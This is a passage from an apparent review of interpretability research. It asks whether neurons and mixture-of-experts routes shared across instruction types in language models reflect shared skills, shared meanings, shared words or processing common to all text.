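The other check compared neuron overlap with four measures of how similar the prompts are. TF-IDF counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. GloVe represents each word by the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. SBERT, a small language model, represents the meaning of whole sentences. The fourth measure uses the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer. The team grouped the tasks by each measure, then tested whether sharing a domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for similarity.

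| Measure | Match with the four domains | Remaining effect of domain on neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen token vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The first column is the adjusted Rand index, and the second is a regression coefficient over 1,035 pairs of tasks. All four coefficients are significant (p < 0.001). TF-IDF barely recovers the groups, so shared words in the prompts explain them poorly. The domain effect is much smaller after controlling for SBERT, the only measure that uses whole sentences. Part of the overlap may therefore reflect what the prompts mean, which would fit the shared-concept explanation as well as the shared-skill one.

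These measures don't cover the answers. Because the team calculated attribution just before the answer, neurons that promote particular answer words, such as digits or names of emotions, could account for some of the overlap within a domain. However, arithmetic in words uses the same neurons as arithmetic in digits, even though its answers are number words, which is evidence that these neurons don't explain all of the overlap.

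Shared format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two labeled examples followed by a third case to label. Three of the social tasks have the same structure. The neurons that these tasks share may match a new case to labeled examples and have little to do with physics. That would still be a shared skill, and many instruction types could use it, but it isn't the skill that the domain's name suggests.

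### From domains to instruction types

The four domains are kinds of thinking, and an instruction type such as summarization can involve several of them. Summarizing a news story about a court case may require grammar, an understanding of motives and some arithmetic. The 46 tasks all have short, definite answers, and none of them is summarization or open-ended writing. Only two of the six types in HexaInst, code and math, have close counterparts among these tasks, and both belong to formal reasoning.

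Neurons shared within a domain also do not necessarily perform a function that all instructions need. Neurons that serve both addition and code count as general because they serve two instruction types, but they may contribute nothing to a summary. The sharp divisions between domains are better explained by several specialized groups of neurons than by a single mechanism for every instruction.

### Neurons that respond to a concept in several languages

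Translation is a useful test of the shared-concept explanation because it changes almost every word but keeps the meaning. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used it to look for neurons that represent 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", in the multilingual model BLOOM-560M. For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that do not, and had another model translate them. They ranked neurons by how well their activation separated the two groups in each language. As with minimal pairs, a neuron that is equally active on all the sentences ranks low.

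On average, two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept (a Jaccard overlap of about 9%). The model has roughly 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share only about 0.5% of their neurons.

A neuron's layer helps show whether it responds to meaning or vocabulary. Many neurons in the first layers distinguished sentences with a concept from those without it, but few did so for the same concept in different languages. Riemenschneider and Frank think these early neurons were probably responding to pieces of words. Sharing between languages was highest in layers 10 to 17 of 24. A single model can therefore contain some neurons that respond to word forms and others that respond to concepts.

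They also tested how the neurons affect the model's output. They took the top 500 neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish text, set them to their typical values for that concept and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it mostly wrote in English, in one case beginning "Strong earthquakes occurred in Japan on Saturday." The neurons had been chosen using only Spanish text, so by then they represented the topic without making the model write in Spanish.

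Written form still mattered to some extent, since languages with the same script tended to share more neurons. But four related languages of southern India also shared many, even though each has its own script. The experiment concerned topics rather than instructions. A neuron for "earthquake" shows that a model can represent a meaning independently of its wording, but not that it has a neuron for "summarize" that helps it carry out the request.

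Other studies find neurons that are active in many languages but don't show that these neurons represent a concept. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, gave the model BLOOMZ-7B the same input in ten languages. On a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, 9.85% of neurons were active on the last token in all ten. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 53.8% to 16.7% in English and from 41.8% to 3.5% in German. Removing a random 15% of neurons had almost no effect.

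The task has three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. An accuracy of 3.5% suggests that the damaged model had largely stopped giving valid answers. That could happen if the neurons represent what the statements mean or if they support writing text of any kind. Wang and colleagues did not compare the neurons with those active on unrelated text, so the result fits both explanations equally well. They also found that almost no neuron stayed in the same category, such as active in all ten languages, across all of a task's examples.

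The results in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) are ambiguous in the same way. The team examined 20 models in six languages, counting each row or column of a model's weight matrices as a "neuron". About 0.3% of these neurons mattered in all six languages, and a similar number mattered in a given language but not in all. Within each model series, newer models with better multilingual skills had a higher ratio of shared to language-specific neurons, and the average correlation between skill and this ratio was 0.92. But the team selected the neurons using ordinary web text, so the shared ones could be independent of language because they do something that all text requires.

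### Experts and paths through the model

In the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-20b, some translations take the same path through the experts. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, traced each token's path by recording its highest-scoring expert in each of layers 8 to 16. Each layer has 32 experts, so there are about 35 trillion possible paths through these nine layers. In roughly ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, "overseas" followed the same path as 海外 and 境外, two Chinese words with much the same meaning. "Cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese word for blood lipids shared another path.

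In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in code. A router that went by vocabulary alone would not separate these uses, nor would it send different word forms along the same route, as happened in the earlier examples.

To see where this pattern comes from, Ye and colleagues split each token's vector h into two parts. The router multiplies h by a matrix R to score the experts, so it can detect only some directions in h. With h = h(visible) + h(blind) and the blind part chosen so that R h(blind) = 0,

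R h = R h(visible)

and only the visible part can affect the choice of expert. The team grouped tokens by each part separately and drew ten tokens from each group. Groups based on the blind part contained 1.1 different tokens on average, so they were mostly repetitions of one word. Groups based on the visible part contained 4.3. In these layers, the information that selects experts is thus much less tied to word forms than the rest of the vector.

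Ye and colleagues do not report how often a word and its translation share a path, so their examples may be unusually striking. Some paths also correspond to a broad category rather than a single concept. One contained "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name of Lenovo, which are all brands.

*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured routing over whole passages in four models, using the same texts in 13 languages. Routing differed most between languages in the first and last layers and least in the middle. The models understood a language better when its middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between difference from English routing and reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE, but only between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

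They then steered the routers of three models toward the middle-layer experts that a task used in English. Scores on math and medical questions in other languages rose by 1% to 2%, while steering in other layers made the models worse. Math and medical texts differed most from general text in the middle layers, although this pattern was weaker than the similarity between translations there. The middle layers therefore treat translations alike and distinguish between kinds of content, as both the shared-skill and the shared-concept explanations predict.

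Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, directly compared the influence of task and language. In each middle layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they picked the 8 of 64 experts whose use increased most on school math problems compared with general text. This excludes experts that are used equally on everything. The lists for the same problems in English, Chinese and Spanish had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.458. The lists for math and for a general-knowledge exam, both in English, had an overlap of 0.054, slightly below the 0.071 for random lists.

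In this model, the choice of experts clearly depended more on the task than on the language. But Deng and colleagues measured routing while the model produced its answers. Worked solutions to math problems contain many of the same digits and symbols in any language, so some of the 0.458 may come from those symbols. A task with answers in ordinary prose, such as summarization, would be a cleaner test.

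## The view that general neurons respond to shared words

Here are two instructions, counting each word as one token:

- Classify the tone of the review as positive or negative
- Write a summary of the review in one or two sentences

The two instructions ask for different tasks but share the words "the", "of", "review" and "or". Suppose a neuron fires only on those four words. It fires on 5 of the 10 tokens (50%) in the first instruction, where "the" occurs twice, and on 4 of the 11 (36%) in the second. A study that counts a neuron as general if it fires on at least 35% of the tokens in both instructions would include this one, although it does nothing to process either instruction.

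If the second request is reworded as "Sum up what this critic thought, using at most two sentences", the task hardly changes, but none of the four words remains and the neuron does not fire. On "the roof of the museum or the library", which isn't an instruction, it fires on 5 of 8 tokens. The vocabulary explanation therefore predicts that when prompts share a task but not wording, or wording but not a task, overlap will follow the wording.

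The selection rule determines which word neurons can pass as general. A frequency rule such as SPARCOM's tends to select neurons that respond to many common words, or to a whole class of them. A neuron that fires only on "review" is active on 10% of the tokens in the first instruction and 9% in the second, far below the cutoff. A magnitude rule can also select this neuron. If its activation is 6 on "review" and zero elsewhere, it averages 0.6 in the first instruction and 0.55 in the second, which passes a cutoff of 0.5.

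### Neurons for single words and short sequences

Neurons that respond to particular words are easy to find. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for them in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector only if it fired at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens, five at most, accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons in the lower half of its layers. Most of them respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title", or "he", "him" and "himself".

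Different layers largely detect different tokens. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens. In the example above, both instructions contain "of the review", so a neuron for that phrase would fire on "review" in each.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) also found word neurons, by comparing GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and looking for neurons that fire on the same inputs in every model. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had a close match in the others. The most common type fires on one word or part of a word and is usually in the first two layers. Others, mostly in layers 4 to 6, respond to the previous token, such as one that fires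 right after a comma. Such a neuron could fire on "review" because "the" comes before it.

The same search also found neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms, and others for topics such as places in Canada. The grammatical neurons may be better candidates for general neurons than the strict token detectors, because a neuron for verb forms has many more chances to fire. Each token detector covers too few words to fire on a large share of an instruction, and token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the roughly 2.4 million neurons in OPT's largest model.

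Chat formatting is another source of shared vocabulary. A program that wraps every instruction in the same chat format puts identical markers into all six instruction types, and for a ten-word question, those markers could make up a large part of the input. Arora and colleagues list a first-layer neuron that responds to the marker at the start of a message header, and a neuron in a later layer that responds to "to" in certain contexts.

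### Same word or same meaning

These neurons show that a model can contain word detectors, but they don't show how much of the overlap between two inputs comes from shared words. Ait Hou and Hwa measured this by separating words from their meanings. They took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people labeled the meaning of each word, and selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions.

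| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each sentence, the researchers recorded the feed-forward neurons' activations at the last token of the target word. They compared these activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The nine models range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and include GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and LLaMA-2.

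In all nine models, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for the shared word and 0.076 for the shared meaning. Jaccard overlap was also higher for the shared word. For that measure, a neuron counted as active if its absolute activation was above the median for the sentence. This selects half of all neurons, so the overlap expected by chance is 33%, and the gap between conditions is more informative than the raw overlap.

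To compare layers and models, Ait Hou and Hwa define a lexical contribution ratio:

ratio = [M(same word, different meaning) − M(different word, same meaning)] / [M(both the same) − M(both different)]

M is the average similarity in each condition. A positive ratio means that a shared word adds more overlap than a shared meaning does. A ratio of 1 means that the shared word accounts for all of the overlap.

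The ratio is easy to misread as the word's share of the overlap. Suppose that sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds s, and that the two effects simply add up. The numerator is then w − s and the denominator w + s, so

ratio = (w − s) / (w + s), and the word's share is w / (w + s) = (1 + ratio) / 2

In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to about 65%. Even in the last layer, a shared word adds nearly twice as much overlap as a shared meaning. These shares should be roughly right, because Ait Hou and Hwa found only a small interaction between the two effects.

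Part of this result follows from how the models work. A model starts with one fixed vector for each token, so "bank" has the same vector before the first layer whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore also computed the ratio for those starting vectors.

| Model | Starting vectors | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
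| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

They argue that the models amplify the effect of word form, because the first-layer ratio exceeds the starting value in every left-to-right model they compared. But the excess is small, at 0.02 to 0.03 in most of these models and 0.10 in LLaMA-2-13B. In BERT, which processes text in both directions, the first layer reduces the ratio. It seems safer to conclude that the models start with a strong effect of word form and never fully remove it.

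The ratio also does not fall steadily. In LLaMA-2-13B it is 0.26 at layer 10, rises to 0.48 at layer 20, and is 0.26 again in the last layer. It is highest at the beginning of the network, where SPARCOM also selected many neurons in the LLaMA-2 models. The vocabulary explanation is most plausible for those early neurons.

### Neurons that detect a word's form

The ratio describes whole layers. To see whether individual neurons respond to words, Ait Hou and Hwa looked for form detectors without using the meaning labels. A form detector for "bank" has to respond about equally strongly in every sentence with "bank", and differently from how it responds to other words. Only afterwards did they check whether these neurons distinguish the word's two senses, using

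sense selectivity = |average for sense A − average for sense B| / standard deviation

They call a neuron blind to sense if this value is below 0.5, and selective if it is above 2. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were blind and only 0.1% were selective.

The 67.3% figure is stronger evidence than it looks. The study has only about ten sentences per sense, so chance variation would push even a neuron that ignored meaning entirely above 0.5 about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore close to what we would expect if nearly all form detectors ignored meaning. However, a neuron unrelated to the word would usually fall below 0.5 too, and the study doesn't give the percentage for randomly chosen neurons.

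Simple classifiers identified the word from the activations with about 85% accuracy, whether they used selective, blind or random groups of neurons. Information about which word the model is reading is thus spread across many neurons, so almost any list of active neurons will carry some of it.

For each of 53 target words, Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced the activations of groups of 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages, at the position of the word. The table shows how much perplexity changed on sentences using each sense of the word.

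| Neurons replaced | Sense A sentences | Sense B sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |
| Blind to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |

Replacing selective neurons mostly affected the sense they respond to, while replacing blind neurons had little effect on either sense. Replacing random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64, so only the result for sense B is clearly larger than the noise. In a separate test, GPT-2 favored words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time. This fell by 8 percentage points without the selective neurons and by less than one point without the blind ones.

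If general neurons are like these blind neurons, they could appear on many lists and still have little effect on the output. But the test replaced activations at a single word and measured the effect on ordinary text, so it doesn't show what would happen when a model is following an instruction.

A neuron or feature can also be blind to a word's sense without being a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa examined features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of more specialized signals. One feature responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes word form, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, and these words have no form in common. It looks more like a feature that is active on text in general. The vocabulary explanation requires neurons that respond to some words and not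 others, so the form detectors are better evidence for it than the blind neurons as a whole.

### From one word to a whole instruction

This study is relevant to instructions because it measures the same kind of unit as SPARCOM, and both studies include LLaMA-2-13B. The effect also holds in modern text. On Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio fell from 0.98 in the first layer to 0.57 in the last, and was higher than on SemCor. If a single shared word makes two activation patterns this similar, instructions that share many words should have overlapping neurons even when the tasks are unrelated.

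It is unclear how much overlap this would produce, because Ait Hou and Hwa compared activations at one matching word, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted them over all the tokens of an instruction, most of which have no match in the other instruction. In the opening example, "tone", "positive" and "negative" occur only in one request and "summary" and "sentences" only in the other, and these unmatched words dilute the effect of the shared ones.

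The 407 target words also differ in kind from the words that instructions most often share, such as "the", "of" and "or". The targets are nouns and verbs, and the team removed 31 very common verbs, including "make" and "give". Common words probably produce overlap, but this experiment doesn't measure how much.

The study deliberately chose words like "bank" so that two sentences could share a word without sharing its meaning. Instructions that share a word seldom use it in different senses. "Review" means the same thing in the classification request and the summarization request, so a neuron active in both could represent either the word or the idea of a review. To tell which, a researcher would have to replace "review" with "critique", or use "review" in a military sense.

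Ait Hou and Hwa suggest a way to reduce the problem. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for a synonym from those for the word itself, which leaves mostly the effect of the word's form. They then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 of these directions, less than 1% of GPT-2's activation dimensions, lowered the average ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 reversed the order, so that synonyms overlapped more than different senses of one word did. If the overlap between two instruction types remained after the same correction, shared word forms would be a less likely cause.

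Even a neuron that detects a particular word may help a model follow an instruction, because the model has to recognize the word "summarize" before it can work out that the user wants a summary. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that neurons which fire for every sense of a word probably represent an early stage, before the model has determined which sense is meant. Voita and colleagues found that token detectors also tend to promote words that could plausibly come next, and that over 80% of them push the model's internal vector away from the token they detect. This may help the model move from representing the current word to predicting the next one.

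The vocabulary explanation has two versions. General neurons may respond to the forms of words that specify the task, such as "summarize", or of words that appear in nearly every request and indicate almost nothing about the task, such as "of". If the general neurons that Zhang and colleagues found mostly respond to words like "of", the overlap reveals very little about how models follow instructions.

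### Does the router follow the word?

The vocabulary explanation has a counterpart for experts in mixture-of-experts models. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, trained a family of these models and studied which of the 32 experts each token went to. The word ending "ed" went to the same few experts whether it came from "preferred" or "led". The researchers called this context-independent specialization and concluded that the router assigns tokens based on their identity rather than their higher-level meaning.

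Similar words also went to the same expert. One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", while another's included "can", "will" and "would". Code and math both made heavy use of expert 21, whose most frequent tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both kinds of text. Xue and colleagues take these shared tokens to be the real reason for the preference, so it need not reflect a shared skill in formal reasoning. The same could be true of the experts that code and math shared in HexaInst.

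*OpenMoE* reported the same behavior in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, probably because Mixtral's developers built it from a model without experts. The OpenMoE model is also an early one, and the paper's plots come from a single layer. Later in 2024, *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* reported that context refines the choice of expert, though much less in decoder layers, the type that left-to-right models use.

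Work from 2026 gives a clearer account of when routing follows words. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router only multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix R. For two tokens, this means that

‖R h₁ − R h₂‖ ≤ ‖R‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖R‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two vectors are close together, their expert scores must be close too. They prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. Whether routing follows words then depends on what the vectors represent. In early layers, a token's vector still depends mainly on which token it is, so the same word tends to go to the same experts. Deeper in the network, attention has mixed in more of the context, and routing depends more on that. They suspect that the uniform behavior in *OpenMoE* was a result of too little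 training.

The inequality works in only one direction, because two very different vectors can also receive similar scores. When gpt-oss-20b read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, it used nearly the same experts in the later layers for both. Their vocabulary explains little of this overlap. The routing diverged only once the model began answering the exam question.

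Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, measured how the word affects which experts a model uses. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 versions of a sorting program. The model runs 8 of 256 experts for each token, so two random sets would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.016. When the same token appeared in programs that worked differently, the overlap was 0.71 in the first layer and averaged 0.48 over all layers, or about 5 shared experts out of 8.

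Different tokens overlapped by 0.18 on average, or between 2 and 3 experts out of 8. That is much less than the overlap for the same token but still 11 times the chance level, and shared words can't explain it. Overlap between different tokens was greatest in the middle layers, where overlap for the same token dipped. All the programs were responses to a single prompt, so the contexts were unusually alike, and both overlaps might be lower across six types of instruction.

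Routing carries a lot of information about words. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a small network that correctly identified 63.1% of tokens from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that each expert has its own vocabulary, because the network used the selections from all 24 layers together.

A list of words describes a single expert poorly. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) listed the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert, then used the lists to predict whether that expert would run on marked tokens in new passages. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted cases that were right with the share of real cases that were found. They compared the lists with descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features, which can take context into account.

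| Model | Token lists | Feature descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.34 | 0.60 |

The token lists scored barely better than the 0.26 that would come from predicting that the expert always runs. However, the comparison puts the vocabulary explanation at somewhat of a disadvantage, because an expert in these models handles about an eighth of all tokens, and 100 entries may cover only a fraction of the words it responds to. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions written by a language model from frequent pairs of neighboring tokens reached 0.42, so describing the wording more fully closed more than half of the gap. A short list also fails because many experts respond to several unrelated things, according to the feature descriptions. For example, one expert runs on both directives in C code and the names of herbs and spices.

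Two instruction types can therefore share an expert because they share words, because they share a context, or because the expert happens to serve an unrelated purpose in each. Common words may matter most for the most widely shared experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that the few experts used for "bank" in both a river sentence and a finance sentence were ones that handle function words. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines neurons within experts and attributes part of their overlap between subject areas to tokens that occur in all of those areas. One of its six models is the Qwen chat model that Zhang and colleagues studied.

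## The view that general neurons serve any text at all

Suppose a model reads a request to classify a review, a request for some code and an encyclopedia paragraph about a lighthouse. A neuron that helps with grammar may be active on all three. A study that compares only the two requests would count this neuron as general, although it is not specific to instructions.

The any-text explanation is that many general neurons serve any text at all. If so, an instruction should share about as many neurons with ordinary prose as with another instruction, and a model should have these neurons before it learns to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues' results fit the second prediction, since more than half of the neurons on each trained model's list were also on the base model's list. They didn't test the first, because they compared instructions only with other instructions.

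Some neurons influence predictions on a wide range of ordinary text, such as the 17 "always on" neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. However, these neurons can't do much by themselves. Six neurons do the job of following "an" with a vowel. In the six layers that contain them, keeping only the always-on neurons did about as much damage as removing those six neurons.

### Seven neurons that fire on most words

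*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examines the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Seven of the layer's 3,072 neurons fire on 79% to 91% of tokens in Wikipedia text, where firing means an activation above 0.1 or below −0.1. Here are four of them.

| Neuron | Share of tokens | Typically fires on | Rarely fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2928 | 91.4% | ordinal numbers, lists, parallel phrases | – |
| 2 | 88.4% | "and", "but" and "also" within a clause | boundaries between clauses |
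| 2460 | 86.0% | "an", "into" and "per" | "According to" |
| 2600 | 79.2% | dollar signs, dates, names | "natural", "social" |

So even neurons that fire on most tokens can stay silent on particular kinds of tokens. The token is usually punctuation or a function word such as "of" when all seven fire, and often a paragraph break or a rare piece of a word when none do. Balogh interprets the seven as detectors of different kinds of normal language.

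Their agreement also indicates how useful the layer is. The layer's feed-forward block raised the probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points on average when none of the seven fired, and lowered it by 2 points when all of them did. Another neuron fires on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven fire and on 0.5% when all of them do, a gap of 94.2 points. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) tested 1,000 random groups of neurons with broadly similar firing rates, and the largest gap was 53.5 points. An untrained GPT-2 had no gap, so the model learned this pattern.

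It is harder to say whether these neurons track predictable text or common words. Balogh reports that the pattern holds after controlling for word frequency, and shows that the model is more confident about the next token when more of the seven fire. But common words are easier to predict, so confidence doesn't separate the two possibilities well.

Whether these neurons count as constantly active depends on the cutoff. They fired on an average of 74.5% of tokens with a cutoff of 0.1, but on only 23.4% with a cutoff of 1. A frequency rule like SPARCOM's, which counts any value above zero, would tend to favor such neurons, while a magnitude rule might leave some of them out. *Darkness Visible* reports ablations of other neurons in the layer but not of these seven, so we can't tell from their activity how much the model depends on them.

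### How a constant core produces overlap

A few always-active neurons would barely affect the overlap between long lists, but the core may be much larger. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) wanted to run language models on small devices by loading only the most important neurons. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 100 prompts each for question answering, summarization and translation. For each task, they kept the 40% of feed-forward neurons in each layer with the highest absolute activation. The overlap was 68% to 72% between any two tasks and about 60% across all three. They conclude that every task uses a stable core of neurons.

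They don't give a formula for overlap. Their wording suggests that it is the share of each list that the tasks have in common, which would make the chance level 40% for two tasks and 16% for three. If they used Jaccard overlap, the chance levels are 25% and about 8%. The reported overlaps are well above chance either way, but 70% is less impressive when compared with a chance level of 40%.

A simple calculation shows that a constant core could account for nearly all of this. Suppose that a quarter of a layer's neurons are on every list because they are active on any text, and that each task fills the rest of its list at random. The random part is 15% of the layer's neurons, drawn from the remaining 75%, so each of those neurons has a 20% chance of selection. As a share of one list, the expected overlaps are

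two tasks: (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2²) / 0.4 = 70%

three tasks: (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³) / 0.4 = 64%

These are close to the reported figures, even though the tasks contribute nothing in this calculation. The core could still perform a skill that all three tasks need. Testing that would require text without a task, which *SelectInfer* doesn't include.

Comparing prompts within each task also suggests that the task has little influence on these lists. Kabakibo and colleagues split each task's prompts into groups of ten and found that the groups' lists overlapped by 58.6% to 69.5% on average, no more than lists from different tasks. The two results aren't fully comparable, however, because groups of ten give noisier lists than groups of 100.

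The study also reports a second overlap between tasks, of only 24% to 26%, as evidence that each task has its own neurons. It again describes comparing the top 40% of neurons for each task, but the same lists can't overlap by both 70% and 25%, even if one figure is a share and the other a Jaccard overlap. The two calculations must differ in some step the study doesn't describe. If the second figure is a Jaccard overlap, it is almost exactly what random lists of that size would give, which makes it poor evidence for specialized neurons.

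### Keystone neurons

A neuron's high activity doesn't show that the model depends on it. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for units that are highly active on every task and whose removal disables the model. They call these keystone neurons, and they count every row or column of the weight matrices in both the attention and feed-forward blocks as a neuron. This gives 1,245,184 units in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. They don't remove the feed-forward members of a keystone set on their own, so their results may depend partly on the attention channels.

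The researchers start with four prompts, one each from the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MATH500 (competition math), EvalPlus (programming) and MGSM (school math in several languages, here Chinese). One set covers file sharing, the distance between two points, a function that identifies non-prime numbers, and some leftover chocolates. The model writes a full answer to each prompt, and the researchers average every unit's absolute activation over the answer's tokens. They keep the units that rank near the top of their own matrix for all four prompts. They then set larger and larger groups of these units to zero, starting with the most active.

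The collapse is expected, since the researchers looked for a group of units large enough to cause it, but the group is surprisingly small. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fails on all four benchmarks without 90 of its units, or 0.0072% of the total. The group makes up less than 0.2% of units in 18 of the 19 models and 0.24% in the other.

Removing the same number of random units usually does far less damage. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team had to remove about 144,000 random units, 1,600 times the size of the keystone set, before all four scores reached zero. Unusually large weights didn't explain the result either. When the team removed units with such weights, in the same number as the keystone set, the model's MMLU score fell only from 71.3% to 67.6%.

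If these units serve any text at all, they should exist before instruction training, and most of them do. In the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 mixture-of-experts families, the base and instruction-tuned models had very similar keystone sets. The sets differed much more in Gemma 3, where instruction training seems to have replaced many of the units.

### Two patterns of perplexity

If keystone units serve any text, removing them should also make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. Ji and colleagues measured this using perplexity on C4, a collection of web text.

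| Model | Units removed | MMLU, normal | MMLU, no keystone units | MMLU, random removal | Perplexity, normal | Perplexity, no keystone units | Perplexity, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 82.1% | 0% | 82.4% | 15.74 | 19.53 | 17.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 71.3% | 0% | 70.6% | 11.78 | 522 | 11.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 75.7% | 0% | 74.5% | 12.42 | 18,824 | 13.83 |
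| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 | 47.7% | 0% | 45.8% | 69.17 | 521 | 500.86 |

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that mean falls from 8.5% to 0.2%. A model this bad at predicting text can't write a sensible answer to anything, so its failure on the benchmarks isn't specific evidence about instructions. Removing 5% of its units at random had a similar effect, as the any-text explanation predicts. Perplexity rose to 447, the math and programming scores fell to zero or close to it, and the MMLU score fell to 18.6%.

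In Qwen3-8B, the probability falls only from 6.4% to 5.1%. The model still predicts web pages almost as well as before but gets every benchmark question wrong. If its 126 keystone units served all text equally, its predictions of web text should have worsened more. The units may do something that matters mostly when the model answers a request, such as tracking the chat format or setting the form of the answer. That would make them better candidates for the shared-skill explanation.

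A less interesting possibility is that a small error can grow into a long stretch of nonsense when the model writes an answer, because it has to continue from its own output. This can't happen when researchers measure perplexity, because they give the model the correct text up to each token. Qwen3-8B does seem fragile in this way. Removing 126 random units left its MMLU score intact but lowered its score on MATH500, where answers involve step-by-step reasoning, from 94.2% to 63.8%.

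A rise in perplexity is also an unreliable sign of worse performance. In the last model in the table, removing random units hardly changed the MMLU score, though it raised perplexity almost as much as removing keystone units did. At least one of the measurements also looks doubtful, since removing random units from Qwen2.5-0.5B supposedly improved its perplexity on C4 from 31.94 to 21.23. The contrast between Qwen3-8B and Llama is worth explaining, but it would be unwise to draw broad conclusions from one model's result.

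### What a score of zero means

Guessing on MMLU's four-option questions would score about 25%, so a score of zero means the model had almost entirely stopped giving answers the scoring program could recognize. The same thing happened gradually with the random removals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the MMLU score fell to 21.4%, then 18.6%, then 4.4%, and finally zero.

The MMLU prompts that the team used to find the units require the model to give its choice on a single line in a fixed format. If the evaluation used the same prompts, a model that understood the question but ended its answer differently would have scored zero, as would a model that repeated one word forever. The study doesn't report how many answers were in a valid format, so we can't tell whether Qwen3-8B lost its understanding of the questions, its ability to finish an answer, or both. Comparing the probabilities that the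 damaged model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D would help, because the model wouldn't have to write anything.

### Does stability rule out vocabulary?

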